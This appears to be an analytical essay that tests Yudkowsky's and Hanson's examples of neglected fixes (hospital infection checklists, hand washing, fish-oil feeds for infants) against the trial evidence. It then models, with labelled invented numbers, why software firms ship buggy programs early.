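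Stronger evidence came later, when Marsteller, Sexton and Hsu (2012) tested the programme by random assignment in *A multicenter, phased, cluster-randomized controlled trial to reduce central line–associated bloodstream infections*. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) concluded from this trial, in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, that hospitals using the programme had improved faster than the general trend. They also described an analysis in which in-hospital mortality fell at 95 Keystone hospitals compared with 364 others in the region, although 30-day mortality did not differ significantly. Pronovost, Watson and Goeschel (2016) reported in *Sustaining Reductions in Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infections in Michigan Intensive Care Units* that infections in Michigan kept falling through 2013.

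Little seems to have kept hospitals from stocking the antiseptic chlorhexidine. When Keystone began, only 13 of the 67 hospitals (19%) included it in their central-line kits. In April 2004 the organisers wrote to the chief executives with the evidence and asked them to stock it. Six weeks later, 43 hospitals (64%) had it on their central-line carts. The letter changed nobody's pay, and no hospital had to wait for another to move first. Aaronson guessed that many bureaucratic failures trace back to one person who could fix them without hurting anyone, and here a letter often seems to have been enough to get that person to act. But these hospitals had already volunteered for a safety project, so other hospitals might have ignored the letter.

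The rest of the country was slow to follow. In late 2007 federal regulators decided that the Michigan team should have treated its project as research on human subjects, and data collection stopped until the regulators relented in February 2008. A national programme began enrolling hospitals in 2009, fifteen years after the trial of full barriers. About 1,000 units eventually joined, and their reported infections fell by roughly 40%. In 2015 Yudkowsky came across a figure of 43% for the drop and looked for a new example.

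### English units that had not joined yet

England tried to copy Michigan's success with a programme called Matching Michigan, which ran in more than 200 intensive care units from April 2009 to March 2011. The units joined in four waves. In adult units, the reported rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same as Michigan's final rate.

The programme itself probably contributed little to the 60% fall in infections. Units joined in four waves, so the organisers could compare those taking part with those still waiting, and both improved equally fast. Each new wave started with a rate close to the one the previous wave had reached after training. Infections that patients had picked up before they reached intensive care also fell, although the programme did nothing about those.

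To find out why, Dixon-Woods and colleagues interviewed 98 members of staff and spent about 910 hours observing 19 units. Seventeen of these units were in the programme. One transformed the way it worked, five stepped up efforts they had already begun, and eleven changed little. The health department had promoted nearly the same practices since 2007, so the trainers were often telling people what they already knew. Some clinicians resented the government's infection campaigns as harsh and assumed that Matching Michigan was another one. The teams in the programme also had less contact with each other than the Michigan teams did. Each wave met for two training days, and so few people joined the conference calls that the organisers stopped holding them.

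This evidence counts against the idea that hospitals don't improve until someone introduces a checklist, though not against chlorhexidine or hand-washing. English hospitals were adopting such precautions anyway, under pressure from the government, and infections were falling. A campaign that many doctors disliked may have worked about as well as Michigan's network of enthusiasts.

Some of the fall may also have come from how units counted. Laboratories confirm a bloodstream infection by growing bacteria from a blood sample, so a unit that takes fewer samples will find fewer infections. In 17 English units that agreed to a check, staff took from about 5 to 40 samples per 100 patient-days. In Michigan, people from outside the unit were supposed to report the infections, but English units chose who reported theirs. English specialists responded by setting up a standard national count, according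 to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*.

### A surgical checklist by order

The World Health Organization also had a 19-item checklist for surgery. In a 2009 study of hospitals that introduced it, the share of patients with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the share who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Thousands of hospitals adopted it. Starting in July 2010, the health ministry in Ontario, Canada, made hospitals publish how often they used a surgical checklist.

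*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after they adopted checklists. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Either change could easily have been due to chance.

The checklist may still have done some good. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and if that drop was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The confidence interval for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% fall to a 3% rise. But a study this large would have detected anything close to the near-halving of deaths reported in 2009.

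Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher at Harvard, doubted such near-perfect figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues pointed to a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose checklists were completed, but staff may have completed them more often in safer operations.

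The Michigan units had to report infections, while the Ontario hospitals had to report completed checklists. A nurse can tick all 19 boxes while nobody in the operating room is listening, and the hospital can still report full compliance. Ontario also didn't require team training. Its result is therefore rather good evidence of what happens when a government orders hospitals to report that they use a checklist, but weak evidence of what checklists do when people follow them.

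### Infections since then

American hospitals have kept improving. According to CDC's *Current HAI Progress Report*, central-line infections fell by 9% from 2023 to 2024, after adjusting for the kinds of patients and units. The American Hospital Association (2024) reported a 15% fall from 2022 to 2023, so the rate fell by about 23% over the two years. Part of this decline was recovery from the pandemic. Hospital infections rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, when wards were short of staff and full of severely ill patients.

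Hospitals count these infections themselves, mostly because Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, requires it. CDC warns that states with stricter audits tend to find more of them. A survey that CDC published in July 2026 is less open to this problem because health officials examined patients' records themselves. According to CIDRAP's *CDC survey data show decline in healthcare-associated infections at US hospitals*, 1 patient in 38 had some kind of hospital infection on a given day in 2023, down from 1 in 31 in 2015 and 1 in 25 in 2011.

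Yudkowsky's first example is largely accurate as history. American hospitals neglected cheap precautions for more than a decade after good trials had shown that they worked. But hospitals changed in response to letters, training, published figures and government pressure, so the neglect was never as stable as he made it sound.

### Who would have gained from a prevented infection?

Before Keystone, the participating units reported 695 central-line infections a year. Pronovost and colleagues cited cost estimates of about $12,000 to $54,000 per infection. Preventing two thirds of these infections would save about $5.5 million to $25 million a year, but the savings wouldn't always go to the hospital.

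Suppose an infection costs a hospital $30,000 to treat. If the insurer pays for each extra day and drug, and those bills total $40,000, the hospital gains $10,000. If the insurer pays a fixed sum for the whole stay, the hospital loses $30,000. Sunil Eappen and colleagues reported in 2013 that, in a system of twelve American hospitals, a privately insured surgical patient with a complication brought in about $39,000 more, after variable costs, than one without. For Medicare patients the difference was less than $2,000. The study covered surgical complications in general, not only infections, and did not account for the other patients a full hospital could have treated in the same bed.

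Executives could have neglected these infections without wanting them to happen, since they had many problems to deal with and little financial reason to start with this one. But money explains less than this suggests, because the Michigan hospitals made the change in 2004, years before Medicare stopped paying extra for such infections.

Nurses were in a better position to see what was going wrong. The surgeon and writer Atul Gawande described how Pronovost asked nurses at Johns Hopkins to watch doctors insert central lines for a month. The doctors skipped at least one step with more than a third of patients. Any of those nurses could have spoken up earlier, but that would have meant arguing with someone senior for the sake of a patient who would never know. Doctors also find it hard to correct their colleagues. *Gender differences in psychosocial determinants of hand hygiene among physicians*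 asked doctors about 14 barriers to cleaning their hands, and difficulty in telling a colleague to do it ranked third, behind emergencies and sore skin.

Pronovost's remedy was to have the hospital's administrators give nurses the authority to stop a doctor, which makes an interruption much less personal. Similarly, in Hanson's example, doing cost accounting doesn't amount to accusing anyone when everybody does it.

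Patients could do little to help. Many people in intensive care are sedated, and for a long time few hospitals published their infection rates. The hidden motives Hanson describes might make families less curious about those rates, but most families could not have found them anyway.

Even a doctor would have trouble seeing the benefit of full precautions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a central line leads to an infection 0.5% of the time with full precautions and 1.5% of the time without them. Among doctors who each insert 50 lines a year, about 78% of the careful ones and 47% of the careless ones would see no infections that year. Yet 100 careless doctors would cause 50 more infections a year than 100 careful ones. Somebody has to add up the cases before anyone can learn from them, and Michigan's units got their totals every month.

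### Why good doctors skip hand washing

Hand cleaning is the simplest item on the checklist and the one hospitals have found hardest to enforce. In one classic comparison, doctors cleaned their hands 30% of the times they should have, and nurses 52%. These rates don't by themselves show that the doctors were arrogant or didn't care.

*Discrepancy between self-reported and observed hand hygiene behavior in nurses and physicians* reports observations in which doctors cleaned their hands only 25% of the time before touching a patient, but 97% of the time after exposure to body fluids. Nurses did so 62% and 87% of the time. Doctors can evidently wash their hands reliably when the danger is to themselves. That would fit a principal–agent problem, in which the doctor bears the nuisance and the patient gets the benefit. But blood on the hands also reminds doctors to wash, while bacteria are invisible,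 so we can't tell from these figures whether doctors skip washing because they are selfish or because they forget.

Glove use accounted for 73% of the doctors' failures to clean their hands before procedures that required it. In a questionnaire, the doctors rated their own hand-cleaning habits more highly than the nurses rated theirs on all five kinds of occasion, though only 11 doctors answered.

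Behavioural research suggests several reasons why doctors who mean to wash their hands might not. Hands that carry bacteria look and feel clean. Washing has no visible result, and if a patient falls ill days later, nobody can trace the infection to one missed wash. A doctor who washes dozens of times a day can easily remember washing for the last patient and think it was for this one. The usual time to wash is on entering the room, when the doctor is also trying to take in a new and perhaps alarming situation. Junior doctors copy their seniors, so if the seniors forget to wash, it becomes normal not to.

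If this is right, more lectures will do little, because most of these doctors already agree they should wash. Staff can also evade surveillance. In *Why Don't Hospital Employees Wash Their Hands?*, Kohn quotes nursing professor Elaine Larson on staff who crawled under a waist-high sensor, and others who swiped their badges and ran the water without washing. Kohn suggests an independent enforcement unit inside the hospital, modelled on Hong Kong's anti-corruption agency. A gentler proposal is a soap whose tint fades after a few minutes, so everyone in the room could see whose hands were clean.

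Keystone had an easier task than improving everyday hand washing, because inserting a central line is a planned procedure, with a cart, a checklist and often a second person standing by. Staff have to wash their hands all day, frequently with nobody watching. A hospital can therefore do very well on central lines while its doctors still go to most patients with unwashed hands.

### Fat for infants who cannot digest food

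Yudkowsky thought his replacement example was even easier to fix. Some babies have too little working bowel to live on milk, so doctors feed them through a vein. For decades, the fat in American versions of this feed came from soybean oil. Soybean oil is rich in omega-6 fatty acids and contains some plant omega-3, but no DHA, the omega-3 that the brain uses to build its cells. The body converts little plant omega-3 into DHA, and too much omega-6 interferes with the conversion. Many babies on long-term intravenous feeding developed liver disease. Yudkowsky blamed soybean oil for liver damage, brain damage and deaths, and said the solution was to match the fats in breast milk.

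He took his numbers from a popular book by Paul and Shou-Ching Jaminet. Doctors gave fish oil to 42 infants who already had liver damage. Three died and one needed a liver transplant. Of 49 similar infants on soybean oil, 12 died and six needed transplants. So about 10% of the infants on fish oil died or needed a transplant, compared with 37% of those on soybean oil. If the oil caused the whole difference, giving fish oil to four infants would prevent about one death or transplant.

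The fish-oil product, Omegaven, was on sale in Europe, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved it, so companies couldn't market it in the United States and doctors needed special permission to use it. Hospitals in Texas and California were treating infants with Omegaven under research protocols in about 2012, so Yudkowsky's claim that only Boston Children's Hospital could provide such a feed that year was too strong. But at other hospitals, a baby could get it only if the doctor had heard of fish oil and would do the paperwork.

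Few people stood to gain much from ending this situation. A manufacturer would have had to pay for trials to win a small market. Journals and hiring committees reward discoveries more than confirmations, so researchers produced dozens of small studies and no large one. Yudkowsky adds that the people who knew about the problem couldn't get attention because so many others were competing for it.

The FDA approved Omegaven in July 2018, twelve years after the Boston doctors published their first two recoveries. The agency relied on data from 82 infants who received Omegaven and 41 who had earlier received soybean oil. The approval covers only children who already have the liver condition. According to the product's label, nobody has shown that Omegaven prevents the condition, or that the ratio of omega-6 to omega-3 explains the recoveries.

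Yudkowsky's explanation has therefore held up less well than the treatment. The Boston infants on fish oil received 1 gram of fat per kilogram of body weight each day, while infants on soybean oil commonly received two or three times as much, so the smaller dose may have helped them. Researchers who compared the two oils at the same low dose stopped the trial after 19 infants because so few in either group developed the condition. Yet in a trial with 136 premature babies, a lower dose of soybean oil did not prevent the condition. Soybean oil also contains plant sterols, which may slow the flow of bile. And fish oil is a poor match for breast milk because it has far more omega-3.

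In 2019 Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical trials, published two reviews of these feeds. The review of premature infants covered 29 randomised trials with 2,037 babies and found no oil clearly better than another at preventing liver disease, improving growth or saving lives. The review of babies born at or near term covered only nine trials with 273 babies, too few for a firm conclusion.

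The claim about brain damage is the hardest to judge. In an Australian-led trial with 1,273 very premature babies, doctors gave about half of them extra DHA by feeding tube. The researchers hoped it would protect the babies' lungs, but lung disease was, if anything, slightly more common with DHA. At the age of five, the children who had received it scored about 3.5 points higher on IQ tests. These babies were also getting milk, so the trial can't show what years of intravenous soybean oil would do. The lung result does suggest that a sound theory about omega-3 was not enough to predict how a supplement would affect babies' lungs.

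Yudkowsky was right about the infants who were already sick. If an infant's liver was failing, the likely alternatives were a transplant or death, so even an unrandomised comparison of 9% with 37% was a good reason to allow fish oil. Infants may well have died because of the years of restricted access. He was overconfident about the other babies on intravenous feeds, because replacing soybean oil for all of them would have needed much better evidence, which the randomised trials have not supplied.

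## Why does it pay a software firm to ship now and debug later?

A software firm usually knows its program still has bugs, and often releases it anyway. David MacIver, in *The economics of software correctness* (2015), pointed out that NASA writes software with very few bugs because a single one could lose it billions of dollars or kill many people. Most firms can't afford NASA's methods. Their customers wouldn't pay the price, and a competitor might release a buggier program two years earlier and have all the users by the time the better one was ready. MacIver, who wrote the testing tool Hypothesis, concluded that shipping buggy software is not a moral failing.

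### Getting to market first

A firm earns nothing from a program until customers can buy it, but it has to pay its programmers every month, so delay is expensive even for a firm with no competitors. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson explained why delay is often much more expensive for a firm with competitors.

Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, started from three features of the software business. A program is worth more to each user when many other people use it. The first copy may cost millions but later copies cost almost nothing, so a price war can push the price towards zero. Switching programs may mean converting files and learning new habits, so users often stay with an inferior product, which economists call lock-in. All three features favour large firms, and together they often leave one firm with most of the market.

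Winning such a market can be very valuable. In theory, a firm's customers are worth as much to it as it would cost them to leave. If a million users would each lose $200 by switching, the firm can charge each of them up to $200 more than an equally good rival could, so together they are worth about $200 million to it. A firm that hopes to win such a market therefore has a strong reason not to spend another year looking for bugs. Anderson described this attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He thought it was perfectly rational in many markets, though cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

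To win the market, a firm also has to attract other firms to write software for its platform. Programmers wrote for the PC before the Mac because they expected the PC to sell better, and the extra programs then made it sell better. Strict security would have made the programmers' work harder, and Anderson gave this as the reason Microsoft put so little of it into Windows 95 and 98. Anderson and Moore added in *Information Security Economics* that a firm may put in more security once it dominates the market, but in a form that makes it harder for customers to leave.

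Software markets can be lopsided. According to figures in *Don't Count Non-Targeted Seeding Out Just Yet* (2025), the top 1% of publishers take more than 90% of the world's mobile app revenue. That doesn't mean the first product usually wins. Microsoft Word, one of Anderson's examples, came out years after WordStar. A firm has to win over most users before a rival does, and sometimes a later, better product manages it. Still, a manager who can't tell how long the opportunity will last may reasonably decide to hurry.

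### Cheap patches and unpaid testers

A software firm can fix a program after selling it by sending every user a patch at almost no cost, whereas a car maker that discovers faulty brakes has to repair every car. *Secure Software*, a Purdue University slide lecture that draws on David Rice's book *Geekonomics*, describes two other advantages of patching. A firm that dominates its market competes mainly with older versions of its own software, and it can push users to buy the new version by no longer patching the old one. It can also use a patch to change the terms of the licence.

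Patches take much more time and money to install than to send. In 2001 Microsoft found a hole in its web server software and immediately offered a patch. Too few people installed it, and less than a month later the Code Red worm was spreading through homes and companies, according to Government Technology. Users may have to spend hours on a patch that causes new problems, or pay someone else to install it. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* explains that users who don't install patches also increase the risk to everyone else on the network. That risk is an externality, meaning that it falls on people who had no part in the decision. The software firm bears little of it, apart from the bad publicity.

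Users also help find bugs. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) describes how firms collect automatic reports when programs crash. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was getting 2.5 million a day by 2010. Microsoft's chief executive told customers in 2002 that such reports had helped the company eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP. Paid testers can't easily replace these reports, because many bugs appear only on a particular user's combination of hardware and software.

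August and Niculescu used a standard model in which people find bugs at a rate proportional to the number left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 50 bugs and the firm's testers find them at a continuous rate of 20% a month. Three more months of testing would leave about 27 bugs (50·e^(−0.6)). If the firm instead releases the program and thousands of users raise the rate to 50% a month, about 11 bugs will be left after three months, and users will have run into the other 39.

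Free testing by users doesn't always lead a firm to release sooner. August and Niculescu found cases in which a firm should wait longer when users report more errors. MacIver warned that users are bad at describing bugs, so developers spend a lot of expensive time working out what went wrong. Some users give up on the program without telling anyone, and others exploit the bugs to steal money or data. In MacIver's view, a firm therefore keeps testing until the next bug would cost more to find than to leave for its users.

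### Choosing a release date

An invented firm can make this rule precise. Its program has 100 bugs when the last feature is finished, and after *t* months of extra testing, 100·e^(−0.2*t*) bugs remain. Each month of delay costs the firm $100,000. Each remaining bug costs it $10,000, for writing a patch, answering complaints and losing a few customers. Its total cost is

C(*t*) = 100,000*t* + 10,000 × 100·e^(−0.2*t*)

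and the derivative, the rate at which this cost changes with further delay, is

C′(*t*) = 100,000 − 200,000·e^(−0.2*t*).

At first, testing removes 20 bugs a month. This saves the firm $200,000 a month, while the delay costs $100,000 a month, so the firm keeps testing. The saving shrinks as bugs become scarcer, and it equals the cost of delay when e^(−0.2*t*) = 1/2, which gives *t* = ln 2/0.2, or about 3.5 months. The firm then ships the program with 50 bugs left in it.

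Suppose each bug also costs users $40,000 in lost work and stolen data. If the firm had to pay that too, each bug would cost it $50,000 and the derivative would be 100,000 − 1,000,000·e^(−0.2*t*). This is zero when e^(−0.2*t*) = 1/10, so the firm would test for ln 10/0.2, or about 11.5 months, and ship with 10 bugs.

| Situation | Cost of a month's delay | Firm's cost per bug | Months of testing | Bugs at release |
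|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm bears only its own costs | $100,000 | $10,000 | 3.5 | 50 |
| Firm also bears users' costs | $100,000 | $50,000 | 11.5 | 10 |
| A rival doubles the cost of delay | $200,000 | $10,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Cheaper patching halves the cost per bug | $100,000 | $5,000 | 0 | 100 |

In the last two rows, the derivative is zero at the start. A rival makes it 200,000 − 200,000·e^(−0.2*t*), and cheaper patching makes it 100,000 − 100,000·e^(−0.2*t*). In both cases, the firm gains nothing by testing and ships at once. Cheaper patching may also help users, if the patches arrive sooner and people install them, but the firm doesn't count that benefit.

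Waiting 11.5 months instead of 3.5 to release the software would cost the firm about $405,000 and save its users $1.6 million. If the users paid the firm $1 million to wait, both sides would be better off, so the early release forgoes a Pareto improvement. But the users are thousands of strangers who would have to collect the money among themselves, and they could not easily check that the firm had done the testing.

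Better programmers might not reduce the number of bugs in the released program. If a month's delay costs *D*, each bug costs *c* and testing finds bugs at a rate *r*, the firm stops testing when *D*/(*rc*) bugs remain, regardless of how many the program started with. If the program had started with 200 bugs, the firm would have tested for 6.9 months and still shipped with 50. Starting with fewer bugs therefore lets the firm ship earlier, unless there are already so few that it wouldn't test at all.

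Better testing helps users. If the firm found bugs twice as fast, it would ship on the same date with 25 bugs instead of 50. MacIver advised making bugs cheaper to find because this helps both firms and users. He makes a tool for that purpose, but the arithmetic supports his advice. The arithmetic also fits his point about NASA. If each bug cost the firm $1 million, it would test for more than two years and stop when the expected number of remaining bugs was one half.

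### The model behind "sell first, fix later"

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a firm that chooses when to release a program and how much to invest in patching it afterwards. An early release gets the program to customers sooner but with more bugs. The two choices reinforce each other, because the ability to patch well makes an early release less risky, and an early release leaves more bugs to patch.

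Their main result is that selling to more people can make the first version worse. Suppose the invented firm's $10,000 per bug is entirely the cost of writing a patch. With twice as many customers, the firm loses twice as much revenue from a month's delay but still needs only one patch for each bug. It is then in the same position as the firm whose rival doubled the cost of delay, so it ships at once.

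With physical goods, the cost of fixing a fault grows with the number of customers. A car maker with twice as many customers loses twice as much from a delay, but it also has twice as many cars to repair for each fault, so the best release date stays the same. Arora and colleagues found that a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods with similar costs, but does more to fix it later.

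The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* also finds that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This seems to contradict the invented example, but it follows from the result about market size. A monopolist keeps its price high, so it sells to fewer people than could benefit from the program, and a firm with fewer customers has less reason to hurry.

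The invented example assumed that users lose nothing while they wait. If each month without the program also cost them $400,000, the best testing period for everyone together would be the 3.5 months that the firm chose for itself. If waiting cost them more than that, the firm would be testing for too long. So even if users bear most of the cost of bugs, a program didn't necessarily come out too early, because that also depends on how much a later release would have cost them.

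Kim (2007), in *Essays on Software Market*, concluded that monopolists provide less security than would be best for society. Kim wrote that the industry was in "a sub-optimal, but self-supporting equilibrium". Customers had learned to put up with poor software, so firms could succeed without improving it, and firms that saw little demand for security considered it a risky investment. Kim's conclusion can be right even if monopolists release programs later than they should, because the model is about how much security a firm provides, not when it releases the program.

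Making a firm bear more of the cost of its bugs may not make it wait, either. *Patching the Cloud* compares ordinary software with software that runs on the vendor's own computers, where the vendor pays more of the cost of defects. In that model, a vendor that runs the software itself does best by releasing earlier, with more defects, and fixing a smaller share of them. It also makes more profit, which may partly explain the earlier release, since a vendor that earns more each month loses more by waiting. In the invented example, the number of bugs at release depends on the cost of delay divided by the cost of a bug, so raising both could make the release earlier or later.

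Some firms now pay outsiders to report security holes. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models these "bug bounties" as a race between honest hackers, who want the reward, and criminals, who want to exploit the hole. Only the first to find it gains anything. A bounty makes the honest hackers search harder, so a serious hole left in the program is less likely to end in disaster, and the firm gains less from further testing. In the basic model, a firm that can run a profitable bounty programme therefore releases earlier than it would without one. Gal-Or and colleagues warn that firms may not release earlier in practice if they can't check the reports and deliver fixes quickly. Automated tools can make both tasks harder by producing many poor or duplicate reports.

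### Bugs that buyers can't see

A careful firm could recover the cost of its testing if buyers paid more for better programs, but buyers often can't tell which programs are better. This is the used-car problem again, which economists call a market for lemons.

The same thing can happen with new software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-tested program is worth $100 to a buyer and a hastily tested one $60, and that careful testing adds $20 to the cost of each copy. If buyers could tell them apart, a careful firm would keep $80 from each sale and a hasty firm $60, so firms would test carefully. If buyers can't tell, and think half of all programs are well tested, they will pay $80 for either. The careful firm then keeps $60 and the hasty firm $80. Firms stop testing carefully, buyers notice that programs have got worse, and the price drops to $60. A firm that went back to careful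 testing would keep only $40.

Buyers notice some bugs, such as a word processor that crashes every afternoon, and can warn their friends. A security hole may stay invisible until someone uses it, so the lemons problem is probably worse for security than for ordinary reliability. Anderson and Moore thought security could be "even worse than a lemons market", because the seller may not know how secure the program is either.

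Anderson's 2001 paper shows why a seller might not know how secure its own software is. In its example, a large program has a million bugs, each turning up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 1%. (Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10%, which are ten times too high for his assumptions.) If only one bug in a hundred matters for security, the attacker needs a hundred times as many hours, but the defender still needs far more. A firm could therefore spend heavily on testing and have little to show a sceptical customer.

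The obvious remedy is to have an expert inspect the program. Under an early American scheme, the Orange Book, the government evaluated products it would rely on itself. Under its successor, the Common Criteria, the seller chose and paid a commercial laboratory to do the evaluation, which created a conflict of interest. Anderson argued that sellers would look for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. He reported that the Common Criteria had not worked satisfactorily in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases he had been involved in. This is weak evidence about the scheme as a whole, because disputed cases are likely to be the worst ones.

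Sellers could also prove their confidence by promising to pay for any damage, but software licences usually say that the seller isn't liable. Kim found that a monopolist would not choose to share the risk with its customers even though it provided too little security. Without such a promise, users bear the $40,000 that each bug costs them in the invented example.

Anderson had some evidence that liability changes how carefully firms behave. When an American bank's customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. American banks spent less on security than the European banks but suffered much less fraud. The countries differed in other ways too, but a lack of money for security can't explain the European banks' carelessness.

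The security expert Bruce Schneier saw the same incentive at SolarWinds, whose network software gave attackers a way into governments and companies around the world. In *SolarWinds and Market Incentives*, written in early 2021, he argued that the company spent too little on security because this was more profitable, while its customers unknowingly carried the risk. According to the New York Times, a security adviser had quit after the company ignored basic recommendations. Schneier said he didn't yet know whether underspending would prove profitable in the end, since the attack might still cost SolarWinds a lot of business.

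### Does it take a rival?

Even without a rival, the invented firm in the first row of the table shipped with five times as many bugs as it would have if it had borne its users' costs. A rival makes the problem worse because choosing a release date becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two such firms, A and B, make competing programs. For each month that one firm releases after the other, the later firm loses $100,000 of sales to the earlier one, on top of the usual $100,000 cost of delay. Each cell shows A's cost and then B's, in thousands of dollars, so lower numbers are better.

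| | B tests for 3.5 months | B ships at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests for 3.5 months** | 847, 847 | 1,193, 653 |
| **A ships at once** | 653, 1,193 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Shipping at once saves A about $193,000 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both ship with 100 bugs, and each ends up about $153,000 worse off than if both had waited.

Sales that move from one firm to another are not a loss to society, because somebody still makes them. So the best testing time for each program, counting users' costs, is still 11.5 months. It may be even longer. If half of the original $100,000 a month was also business that would go to another firm, delay costs society only $50,000 a month, and the best time to ship is after about 15 months, with five bugs left.

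Rivalry doesn't always create a dilemma. If patching is cheap enough that each bug costs a firm only $5,000, shipping at once costs the firm $500,000, while waiting 3.5 months costs about $597,000 even if its rival also waits. Both firms then prefer both shipping at once to both waiting, and only the users would like them to slow down. Rivalry could also encourage testing if buyers could judge quality, since the later firm might win customers with a better product.

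Arora and colleagues found that, in the two-firm version of their model, the firm with the more valuable product enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its first version has more bugs, but it invests more in patching, so its customers may still be better off.

Studies of real firms have looked at patches more than at release dates. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) compared flaws shared by different numbers of firms. They found that a firm's patching speed depended both on rivals with the same flaw and on firms in other markets that had it. Jo's study of web browsers (described in *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?*, 2019) found that firms responded better to security flaws when fewer of them dominated the market. Browsers are free, so this may not apply to paid software, but it is a reason to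 doubt that more competition always means better maintenance.

An enforceable agreement could get the two invented firms out of their dilemma. Both would test for 3.5 months, and each would save $153,000. But they would have no reason to agree on a longer delay, because each would choose 3.5 months if it had no rival. Each program would ship with 50 bugs instead of 100, and its users would still bear $2 million in costs.

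## Is released software worse than its users would choose?

Users might prefer a program with fifty bugs that cost them $2 million to a cleaner one that came out eight months later. Each month of testing finds fewer bugs than the last, and users spend that month without the program. At some point most of them would rather have it with its remaining bugs. MacIver argued in *The economics of software correctness* that users had already shown what they were willing to pay, and that correct software would cost more than that.

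People who have lost a day's work to a crash may say they would pay for a more reliable program, but that program would probably do less. Programmers who spend a year removing bugs can't spend that year adding features. An office that switched to the more reliable program might call the help desk less often about crashes and more often about things the program couldn't do.

A firm that releases early also learns which bugs matter. *Hardening in the field* (2026) describes a start-up whose head of engineering wanted to ship any product that was basically good enough, then fix the defects that troubled customers. As an invented example, suppose a program has 100 known bugs, each costs $5,000 to fix, and only ten will ever trouble anyone. Fixing them all before release would cost $500,000, while releasing the program and fixing only the bugs that users complain about would cost $50,000. That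 saves $450,000, so it is worth doing unless the ten bugs cost users more than that before the firm fixes them.

One of the start-up's project managers compared this to a restaurant that serves raw ingredients and hopes the meal will cook at the table. The start-up later ran beta programmes, in which customers who are keen to have a new product can choose to get it early and accept that it may fail. Suppose getting a program three months early is worth $1,000 to an eager user and $100 to a cautious one, and the bugs cost either of them $300. If both can choose, the eager user takes the early version and gains $700 overall, while the cautious user waits. If the firm holds the program back to protect cautious users, each eager user loses that $700. If it makes everyone take the early version, each cautious user loses $200.

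Hanson made a similar argument about risks from AI in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. He said people should leave most problems until they "show themselves in a substantial form", because people will know more and have more resources by then. He compared preparing too early to asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war. He allowed for exceptions, such as a problem that arrives so suddenly that nobody can influence it afterwards, but he thought many people overestimated the chance of this with AI.

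### When the defence works

The case for early release assumes that users know roughly what they are getting, bear the harm themselves, and can recover when something goes wrong. An eager user who expects $300 worth of trouble and gets $3,000 worth didn't choose the extra trouble. Users soon learn how often a program crashes, but they can rarely tell how many security holes it has.

Strong sales show that buyers prefer a program to the others on sale, but not whether they would prefer a better-tested version that no firm has made.

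The harm may also fall on someone other than the person who accepted the risk. A manager who buys cheap software for a clinic puts patients' records at risk. The owner of a hijacked home computer may notice nothing while it sends spam to thousands of strangers.

*Hardening in the field* suggests asking whether a product can hurt people and how easily they can recover from a failure. A player whose game crashes loses ten minutes. A patch can stop the next theft of medical records, but it can't get back the records that thieves have already copied.

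### Do late fixes cost a hundred times more?

Many programmers believe that early release is a mistake even for the firm, because bugs become far more expensive to fix over time. According to a well-known textbook by Roger Pressman, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing, and 60 to 100 after release.

In *Rubric*, Laurent Bossavit, a programmer who checks the sources of such claims, traced these numbers to 1981 course notes from IBM's Systems Sciences Institute. The institute was a training programme for employees, not a research body. If there was ever any project data behind the numbers, it dates from 1981 or earlier.

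Bossavit found in *Diseased disciplines* that many writers cite a 1999 presentation by Robert Grady for a chart in which a mistake in a program's requirements costs more the later it is found. Grady's actual chart covered only bugs found after release, and compared them by when the mistake was made. In an article ten years earlier, apparently about the same study, Grady wrote that the time spent on fixes hadn't been recorded accurately, so he had used averages from other studies.

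In *An apology to readers of Test-Driven iOS Development*, the textbook's author goes back to the references for a cost table in the book. One of them said only that projects at Hughes Aircraft had run 6% over budget in 1987 and 3% over in 1990.

In the largest direct test, *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues studied 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014 in which developers logged their working time by the minute. For each review or test, they divided the time it took by the number of defects fixed in it. The median times per defect differ greatly from Pressman's.

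| Where the mistake was | Fixed in the first review | Fixed in system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

The only statistically significant increase was for mistakes in planning, which took 8 minutes to fix in an early review and 24 minutes once developers were testing individual pieces of code. That is a threefold increase, far less than a hundredfold one. Some of the smaller increases may also be real, because the statistical tests were strict and the times varied widely.

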